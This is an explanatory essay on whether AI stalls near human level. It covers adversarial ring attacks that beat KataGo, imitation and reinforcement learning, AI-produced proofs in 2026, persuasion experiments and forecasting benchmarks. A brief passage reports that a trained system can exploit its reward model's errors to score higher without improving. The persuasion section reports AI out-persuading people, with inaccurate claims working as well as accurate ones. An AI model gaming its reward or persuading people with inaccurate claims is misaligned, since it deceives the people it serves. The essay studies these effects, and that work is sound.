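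### Why the flaw is hard to repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a cause in a comment on that post. The network may evaluate a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. A simple method of this kind would work in over 99.9% of positions but fail when the stones form a ring. Self-play produces few such rings, so training gives the network few examples from which to learn a better method.

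In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that start with a ring attack already under way. These made up 0.08% of its training games at first and a few tenths of a percent later. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary, even with very little search. After more training against that version, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

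Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

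| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some form of ring. The vision transformer's losses are evidence against Wu's explanation, or at least show that changing the type of network isn't enough to prevent such losses. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against copies of itself, which share its weaknesses, has little chance to discover them.

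The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the attacker in the table's first row won 27% of its games when KataGo made 65,536 visits. But the researchers found a new kind of flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. An attacker exploiting this flaw won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo still plays above human level.

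Training a program to defend against any one known attack takes little computing power. Finding enough different attacks to train on is harder, and in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. People learn such defenses much faster. Tseng and colleagues note that a person who understands the ring attack can easily explain to a novice how to defend against it, whereas KataGo still lost to new variations after seeing a very large number of examples.

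Those tests date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a complete repair since, though KataGo may have become harder to exploit. Shin Jin-seo, who called games against AI without a handicap unwinnable, had studied KataGo for months before his handicap match in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). If the ring attack were still easy for a person to use, he could presumably have learned it. But he may have meant only that the games are unwinnable by normal play.

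Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, and suggest that some other training methods, including one used for successful poker programs, might produce fewer flaws of this kind. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they thought a robust program should be easy to build for it. The rules are fixed, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and the programs are already far stronger than people.

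### When opponents learn

Shin's match also shows that people can gain on a program without finding a dramatic flaw. He noticed that KataGo, unlike a human, doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. In a handicap game the program starts behind, so this helps the human from the first move. According to NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」*, he gave up his usual style for an extremely defensive one, which he found painful. He won with a handicap of two stones, although some analysts had thought that even the best players might need six against top programs.

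The result therefore partly reflects Shin's preparation. The professional Park Jung-sang thought that without ten years of training with AI, people would have struggled even with three stones. Shin wasn't confident that he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones. If KataGo plays worse when it is behind, the match also understates its lead in even games, and handicap matches measure skill less accurately than they seem to.

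A forecaster therefore needs to know what the opponent knows as well as the skill gap, because *f* in the formula above depends on it. Against a professional who has never heard of the ring attack, *f* is close to zero, and KataGo wins nearly every game. Against Pelrine, *f* was above 0.9 on the server, so KataGo's win probability was below 10%. The Elo formula would put the program at least 380 points behind him. Knowing the attack was enough to give him this lead, without any improvement in his general play or decline in the program's.

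A forecaster who allows for flaws should be less impressed by a single human win than someone who uses a beta prior, and should ask whether anyone can repeat it. She should also be less certain that even a vastly stronger program will win. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the human has a method that wins nine games out of ten, and that the program otherwise always wins. She should then give the program a 91% chance of winning the first game, however large its lead in ordinary play.

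In Go, the Kasparov Window has lasted far longer than the three or four months that AlphaGo seems to have spent in the near-even range. ELF OpenGo, from 2019, was vulnerable to the ring attack, and a human expert could still beat KataGo's May 2024 version with a variant of that attack. The window was therefore open for at least five years, although for about the first three nobody seems to have known how to exploit the weakness.

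Close matches are uncommon even when the window is long. Against a program with an exploitable flaw, a person loses almost every game without a working method and wins almost every game with one as good as Pelrine's, so learning the method can turn lopsided losses into lopsided wins against the same program. If the person has a 90% chance of winning each game, a five-game match ends 5–0 about 59% of the time and 3–2 only about 7% of the time.

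## Whether learning from people holds AI at their level

The programs that surpassed the best Go players learned much of their skill by playing against themselves, and the rules of Go determined who won. Language models depend far more on people. Developers train them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote, then often adjust them using people's ratings of their answers.

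AI's dependence on learning from people is the most concrete reason to expect a plateau near human level. A model that predicted human writing perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes along with their insights. Human ratings may not take it much further, because it can't learn from them which of two answers is better if the raters can't tell.

### What a perfect copy can do

The claim about imitation has a short proof. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, imagine *k* experts who answer the same questions, and a model that has learned to give each answer exactly as often as the experts do. If the experts' scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, then:

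score of the copy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

A model that perfectly copies a mixed group of experts performs at their average level, so it can't beat the best expert. It does worse than that expert unless all of them are equally good.

The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any question. In real text, doctors tend to write about medicine and lawyers about law. A model that copied both would have a wider range than either, but it wouldn't beat doctors at medicine.

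### Predicting people can be harder than imitating them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. The page's author only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting the page from left to right reaches the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists write a results section after running the experiment, but the model has to predict the results without running anything. A model only as clever as the people who wrote its training text would therefore make prediction errors that a cleverer one could avoid.

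Yudkowsky uses the example of factoring very large numbers only to show that the training task has no ceiling at human level. He doesn't expect language models to do it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that, at one level, people are predictors too, because their brains predict what they will sense next, so calling a system a predictor reveals little about what it can do.

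Readers objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human", since predicting everything one will see also has no upper limit. In the comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, he replied that he was answering only the argument that AI can't become smarter than the text it imitates. His critics mostly accept that answer. Another reader objected, more damagingly, that the argument doesn't show that models of a realistic size, with a realistic amount of text, will get anywhere near such good predictions.

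A model can also be better at predicting text than its own writing shows. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a man well enough to guess which errors he will make. When she plays him, she makes his errors, even if she is much cleverer than he is. A model that simply continues a mediocre essay should likewise keep it mediocre. Its extra ability would show only where the author knew something that the earlier text doesn't reveal, as with the primes or the experiment. Elsewhere, developers need another way to bring out that ability.

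### Removing the mistakes that people don't share

One way a model can outperform the people it learns from is to pick the likeliest answer instead of giving each answer as often as they do. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a chess position, and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. A model that copies these players perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks their most common move plays the best move every time, even though most players get the position wrong.

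A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely answers. At temperature *T*, an answer with probability *q* usually gets a weight of *q*^(1/*T*). At a temperature of 1, the model copies its data. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of the best move from 40% to 73%. Near zero, the model almost always chooses the most common move, as a majority vote would.

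Zhang and colleagues tested this with small language models that learned chess from written records of games on the website Lichess. The models saw the moves and results, but nobody told them the rules or showed them a board. One model trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, another on games between players rated up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. The researchers then worked out each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

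At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. Lichess ratings are on a scale similar to Elo's, so the first model would score roughly 95% against the strongest players it had learned from. Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is consistent with the vote mainly removing occasional blunders.

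The third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its data were too uniform. A player rated 1,000 may play like one rated 1,500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1,500 doesn't play like one rated 2,000 with random mistakes added. A vote among players rated 1,500 can't supply the knowledge they all lack. Moves in common positions varied less in the data from stronger players, which supports this explanation. But none of the three models got clearly above 1,500, so the limit may also have come from their small size.

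The vote also fails when most people share a mistake. If 60% of players choose the same blunder, the low-temperature model makes it every time, while a perfect copy of the players would make it only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues caution that their experiment is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Averaging can take AI somewhat past the people it learns from, but the gain should be smallest at the top of the human range, where people make few careless errors.

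### Learning from results

Training on results can supply knowledge that human examples lack. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* says that human data "may impose a ceiling" on a system's performance. DeepMind tested this with two networks of the same design. One learned to predict moves from games people had played on an online server. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

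AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without training on any human moves. In each position, a search looked ahead and usually found a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to choose the search's move and to predict who would win the game, with the winner determined by the rules of Go. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

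After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network correctly predicted 49.0% of the moves in a collection of professional games, while the network trained on human games predicted 54.3%. But AlphaGo Zero had become the stronger player within the first 24 hours. Its network was also better at predicting who would win the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

An AI that starts from human games can still surpass human level if it also learns from results. AlphaGo Master was trained partly on human data, and it beat professionals 60–0. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human data, later reached a rating 327 points higher, so the human data may have made Master somewhat weaker.

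The blog post *A ceiling for human expertise* draws a bolder conclusion, which its evidence doesn't support. It argues that professionals must choose a worse move at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero disagrees with them on about half of all moves and plays far better than they do. It adds that experts in messier fields should do no better, since Go suits human learning unusually well. But two moves can be equally good, and the figure of one half comes from comparing professionals with AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without its search. The network alone had a rating of only 3,055 on DeepMind's scale, well below the roughly 3,600 of top professionals, so many of the disagreements may be the network's mistakes.

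### Does the same training make language models more capable?

Language models can learn from results too. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares the final answers with the correct one or runs tests on the code. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. The model doesn't need a person to demonstrate or rate the solutions. But it starts out as a predictor of human text, and it can only learn from correct solutions it already finds at least occasionally.

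Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this training lets models solve new problems or only makes them solve the same problems more reliably. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *c* of solving a problem on each attempt, then:

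chance of solving it within k attempts = 1 − (1 − c)^k

On a hypothetical test, half of the problems are easy and half are hard. Before training, a model solves an easy problem 40% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. Training raises its success rate on easy problems to 80% but lowers its rate on hard ones to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
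| 1 | 20.5% | 40% |
| 4 | 45% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the versions before this training) overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On another test, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied doesn't produce new reasoning and may even narrow what a model can do.

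One possible explanation is that the base models reached some right answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting a solution only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and concludes by this measure that the training encourages correct reasoning. But luck can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard but solvable problems and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They also saw the reversal in programming, where guesses almost never pass every test.

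Other researchers have tested whether models can combine old skills in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions with structures they hadn't seen in training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first. The smallest model then solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on single problems. The largest solved 78%, compared with 58%.

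Evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models wholly new skills is weaker. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers showed some models only one way of reasoning about a problem, either forwards or backwards, and others both ways. Reinforcement learning taught the models that had seen both ways to pick the right one. It also helped the models that had seen only one way with longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 50–60% because they had no better strategy to choose. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarises the research similarly: models may learn to combine skills from their earlier training, but how far they can learn completely new ones remains unclear.

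*KARL* (2026) makes the clearest claim to the contrary. It trained agents, which are systems that work through a task over many steps, and the trained model did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. But Yue and colleagues gave their models hundreds of attempts, and some of the reversals they saw needed that many. *KARL* therefore shows a large practical gain but doesn't rule out that the base model would have caught up with more attempts.

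Short training runs seem to do little except improve reliability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Longer training also improved reasoning modestly. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) first trained a model on 1,200 worked solutions, which raised its accuracy on hard problems from about 31% to 79%. Reinforcement learning after that added 0.22 percentage points, which could be chance, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar problems. But it lasted only 60 steps, so the study is weak evidence about long training runs. Researchers still disagree about whether prolonged training expands what a model can solve, according to *Sharpening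 Tax in Post-Training* (2026).

The distinction between reliability and new ability may matter less than it seems from the dispute. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a billion attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it succeeds about 21% of the time. It hasn't learned any new kind of step, but it can now typically complete in a few attempts a proof that was out of reach in practice. This helps only if the model could already take every step, so it could still fail on a problem that needs even one new idea.

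Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they found is whatever the base model can produce in hundreds of attempts, which could be below or above the level of the best human experts. They also found that a model can exceed its limit by learning from a stronger model's solutions, but the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. They think more training and longer interaction with an environment might also raise the limit. The models they tested are small by today's standards.

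### Mathematics that nobody had published

People already know the solutions to Olympiad problems. But in the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to announce proofs of results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A system that could only repeat what people had written couldn't have produced these proofs.

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the equations for fluid flow can break down. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step. Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026) reports that OpenAI was in a dispute with mathematicians who had published their own Lean proofs. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl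 of controversy* (2026) mentions rumours about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial. If the proof relied on unpublished human work, it would be weaker evidence that AI can go beyond people.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code meant to check the proof doesn't match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

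On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a turning needle needs, from three dimensions to any number. Another contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a group including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 will check the work.

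The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of another famous open problem. A committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code prove the right statement, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

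Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him, supplying key steps that he can't yet fully explain. The mathematician James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. When the article appeared, nobody outside the team had reported checking that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

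People have had little time to check these results, and some may turn out to be wrong. The Yang–Mills result currently has the best support, because outside experts have compared the code with the problem. If it is correct, learning from human text doesn't limit AI to what people have already worked out.

The Yang–Mills proof doesn't show that AI can prove things that people never could. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished this half of it by the 1990s. He expects the other half, where AI has no such work to build on, to remain unsolved for a long time. The proof might therefore owe more to sustained work with known methods than to new ideas. It also can't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because OpenAI hasn't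 released the model and so outside researchers can't compare it with its base version.

### When people have to judge the answer

The physicists could approve a proof they didn't fully understand because software had checked its logic. A reliable check that is easy to run removes the grading limit, since the checker doesn't have to be as capable as the system it checks. The rules of a game provide such a check. Tests provide only a partial one for programs, since code that passes them can still be badly designed. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on checkable answers as highly effective but confined to tasks like mathematics and competitive programming.

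For most other work, such as giving advice or writing an essay, no program can decide whether the result is good. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a reward model only approximates these preferences, and that the system being trained can find where it is wrong. Further training may then produce answers that score higher without being better.

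A system that learns from people's ratings can surpass the raters, because people can often recognise a better joke or a clearer explanation than they could have written. It stops improving only when the raters can no longer tell which of its answers is better.

Using more raters can raise that point. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of 101 raters then picks the better answer about 84% of the time. But if a persuasive mistake misleads most people, so that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding raters would make the training worse. As with the chess players, combining many people's judgments cancels out their independent errors but reinforces the errors they share.

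Better graders might also help. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes training a model on open-ended tasks with other language models as graders. The trained model's answers beat the base model's 70% of the time when it was trained with the largest grader, compared with 55.8% when the grader's parameters were random. But all the graders were small models, and none was above human level. A grader that has learned what is good from people may share their blind spots.

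Recent mathematics shows this difference within one field. Software can check whether a proof is correct, but only people can say whether it helps them understand why the result is true. AI has advanced very quickly at producing proofs, yet mathematicians complain that the resulting papers are almost impossible to read. Rapid progress on the part of a job that software can check therefore needn't bring equal progress on the part that people judge. This doesn't show that AI explanations have reached a plateau, since companies may simply have put little effort into clear writing.

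A plateau caused by learning from people is most plausible where no program can check the work, experts share the same misconceptions, and outcomes take years to appear. Long-range economic policy is one example. A government that follows an AI system's advice may wait a decade to see the effects, and even then it won't know what would have happened otherwise. Until the effects appear, the system can learn only from what experts have written and which proposals they find convincing. It could become better informed and more consistent than any one expert and still repeat the mistakes they all make.

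## Tasks that may leave little room above the best people

Even an AI system that is not limited by human data may end up only slightly better than experts if the task leaves little room for improvement. Intelligence does not help anyone predict the toss of a fair coin, for example. Many practical tasks may be partly like this, because luck affects the outcome or nobody has the information needed to predict it.

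### The best possible forecast

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *q* and someone forecasts *f*, then:

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The forecaster can reduce only the second term. For events with a true chance of 70%, the first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so no forecaster can expect a score below 0.21. A good forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and always says 50% will get 0.25. A perfect forecaster therefore beats the good one by only 0.01.

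But the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose half of these events really have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, and anyone who reads a certain obscure document can tell which is which. The best possible score is still 0.21 for people who haven't read it, but 0.17 (the average of 0.09 and 0.25) for those who have. So a system may do better than the apparent limit if it reads far more than people can.

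### How much room games left

After AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol, some observers wondered whether the best Go players were already so close to perfect that no program could be much better. Cho Chikun, one of the leading players of the twentieth century, had reportedly already guessed that he would need about four handicap stones against God. Shin Jin-seo narrowly beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which suggests that Cho's guess was reasonable, though today's programs may still be well short of perfect.

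Four stones is small compared with the range of human skill. Amateur ranks are roughly one stone apart, and a beginner is more than thirty stones behind a top professional. Yet Shin considered games against top programs unwinnable without a handicap, though only part of those four stones separated him from them. A task can therefore leave little room above the best people on one scale while the better player still wins almost every time.

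Chess left a similar amount of room. In 2016 the program Komodo won a four-game match against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura while giving him a different advantage in each game, such as an extra pawn or four free moves at the start. In 2020 Komodo gave David Smerdon the advantage of a knight and lost. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, has estimated that perfect play would rate around 3,600 Elo points. The best program of 2024 was rated slightly higher, so Regan's estimate may be too low, or the best programs may have almost no room left to improve.

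English draughts left less room above the best players. The game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and Marion Tinsley lost only a handful of games in a career of over forty years, so no program could have beaten him often.

A task that involves luck can still leave much room above the best people. Poker players can't know which cards will come, and the better player often loses a hand, which makes a lead harder to see. But the AI program Libratus still beat four professionals by a wide margin over 120,000 hands.

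### The case that people are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games like chess are unusual. They think human limitations are serious enough for AI to go far beyond people in only a few real-world tasks. They expect many other tasks to have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the world, and believe that people are already close to that limit.

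In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

If the best people are already close to the limit at these tasks, an AI that redesigned itself to be smarter wouldn't gain much at them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a scandal that hasn't happened yet may decide an election, and an AI can't foresee it just by thinking more.

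The argument needs two claims, that the limit exists and that people are near it. Hardly anyone disputes the first.

### What expertise research suggests

Kaj Sotala, who studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts that prediction has limits. But in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), he denies that people are therefore anywhere near those limits. He bases his case on research into how people become experts.

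According to that research, experts build detailed mental models of their field by practising and seeing the results. Weather forecasters face the same kind of problem every day and soon learn whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never learn the answer. Sotala cites a 1992 list that puts weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the professions that perform well, and intelligence analysts, parole officers and stock brokers among those that perform badly.

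An expert can therefore do badly for two reasons. The events may be unpredictable, in which case a machine will do badly too. Or the events may be predictable, but the expert gets too little feedback to learn the patterns, in which case a machine that can study many more cases may do much better.

Sotala's most useful evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. The best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information. This is good evidence that trained people can fall well short of the limit. The superforecasters also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. In the first year their Brier score was 0.125, against 0.185 for the others, on the scale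 used here, which is half as long as Sotala's.

Some forecasts may be impossible for anyone to make. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, discuss an earlier study by Tetlock in which experts predicted long-term political events no better than people who just read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible. Hitler, Stalin and Mao each came from a fertilised egg that could have been female, and nobody could have forecast the twentieth century without knowing in advance that all three would be male.

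Sotala concluded in 2016 that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. He had to infer this from differences between people, but AI results are now available for both tests that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured the effect as the change in these ratings minus the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

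The researchers compared AI with several groups of people, each given more help than the last. The ordinary participants received little besides hourly pay. The selected participants had finished in roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

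| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters' row compares them with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use AI's average over all three experiments. AI had a large lead over the elite debaters, moving people about one and a half times as far. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and none reliably exceeded AI's.

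Coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and see what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to about their length and speed. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits in place, AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

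Persuasion doesn't require messages to be short and slow, and people's typing speed had kept them far from the limit of the task. AI does seem to be no better than a top debater at choosing what to say in fifty words, and one could read this as support for Narayanan and Kapoor. But parity at human speed doesn't show that either side had reached a limit, because better arguments may have been available to both.

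The final experiment tested behaviour. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so AI's effect was more than three times as large.

The effects of a single conversation mostly faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over people, which was large on the day, had fallen to 1.5. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

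Even the large lead doesn't quite refute the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*. The debaters and canvassers count as trained people, but each of them worked alone, and the experiments prevented them from pasting in prepared text. A team with a library of ready-made answers might have matched much of AI's speed. Changing one's mind about a policy also isn't acting against one's self-interest. Giving up part of a £1 bonus comes closest, but the amount is tiny and many people are happy to support a children's charity. Persuading someone to hand over their savings could be much harder.

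The results are strong evidence against the broader claim that people are near the limit of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found AI more persuasive than paid human persuaders and political consultants. But the people tested were strangers to their audience and communicated only in text, so a trusted friend or an experienced salesperson might do better.

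### Forecasting

AI's results in forecasting are much closer to those of people. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round, the language model GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. The institute expected AI to match the superforecasters in late 2026 if it kept improving at the same rate.

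In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between AI and superforecasters had become too small to detect. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. AI had already caught up on questions about data series such as share prices, where looking up a lot of past data helps.

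The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. The institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and admits that these estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI keeps improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. As recently as April, superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

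Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than that price, and that none reliably beat it. Two forecasters who stay close to the price will get similar scores even if one is much better at forecasting without it.

In live tournaments, AI systems compete against people's current forecasts rather than a frozen baseline. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and an AI came third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the summer cup. Jeffrey Liang had built the winning bot in under 150 hours.

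The cup shows that AI can beat strong human forecasters, but not how far ahead of the best it is. Its entrants aren't necessarily the world's top forecasters, and coming first among hundreds takes some luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such wins to exhibition matches.

Metaculus also runs a stricter test, closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions, and Metaculus combines each side's forecasts into one. The score is logarithmic, so −20 on a yes-or-no question means the bots gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened.

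| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. In the spring analysis, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4, so the bots were very unlikely to be far ahead. The summer result is the closest yet (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did.

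The forecasting prediction has held so far. Trained people working as a team are roughly level with AI, even on questions well beyond geopolitics. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, but on this evidence, only "soon to be falsified" is defensible for forecasting. The human team may have had some help from AI, since many top forecasters now use it for research.

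Parity doesn't show that people and AI have both reached the limit. A system on its way past people also has to be level with them at some point, and the bots went from a clear loss to near parity in about a year. If the limit of the task stopped them, their scores should stay level with the professionals' as the underlying models improve.

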